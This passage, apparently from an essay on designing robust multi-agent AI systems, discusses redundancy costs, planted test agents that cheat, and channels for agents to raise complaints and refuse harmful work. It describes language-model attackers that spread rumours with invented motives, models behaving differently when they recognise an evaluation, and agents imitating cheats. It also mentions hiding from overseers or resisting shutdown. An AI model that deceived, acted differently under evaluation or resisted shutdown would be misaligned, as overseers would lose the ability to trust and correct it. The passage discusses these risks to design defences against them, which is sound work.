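Spare capacity should be easier to add in software than in an ant colony, because a designer can start another copy of an agent when it is needed. Having several agents do every task costs more. In *AgentCity*, using seven agents per task brings an improvement of only 4.7 per cent, at 2.33 times the execution cost. Agents built on different models would protect better against shared faults, without any of them having to defect.

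Test agents could replace the defectors that keep cooperators vigilant. In the earlier ten-round example, a population of 1,000 would need about 23 test agents to make checking worthwhile. They could return whatever they took, but the other agents would have to care about the temporary loss, or they would gain nothing by checking.

Testing can also expose weaknesses that ordinary cheats would miss. Ng and Shen rewrote the instructions for their language-model attackers five times. Honest agents earned 13.3 per cent less against the final version than against simple programmed cheats. The attackers flooded honest agents with tempting offers and spread rumours that attached invented motives to real trades. Honest agents could confirm that the trades had happened but could not check the motives.

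Such tests are less useful if agents notice them, and the Cooperative AI Foundation cites evidence that models behave differently when they recognize an evaluation. Agents may also copy the test agents. Many agents in Vaid's experiments imitated cheats even after a reviewer had rejected them, so designers should keep the test agents' methods out of any record that other agents can read.

To protect dissent, a system must do more than let agents complain. In Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment, nobody was reading the agents' complaints. A better system would send complaints to someone who can pause a disputed result, and would not penalize agents for honest complaints that turn out to be wrong. Its contracts would also let an agent keep its payment or deposit if it refuses to help with something harmful.

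Some agents will abuse this protection. A fee for complaining would discourage false reports, but honest agents might then stay silent too. It may work better to charge only agents that repeatedly make reports they know to be false. The protection should cover open refusal but not hiding from overseers or resisting shutdown, because an agent can refuse to take part in something and still let people inspect it or turn it off.
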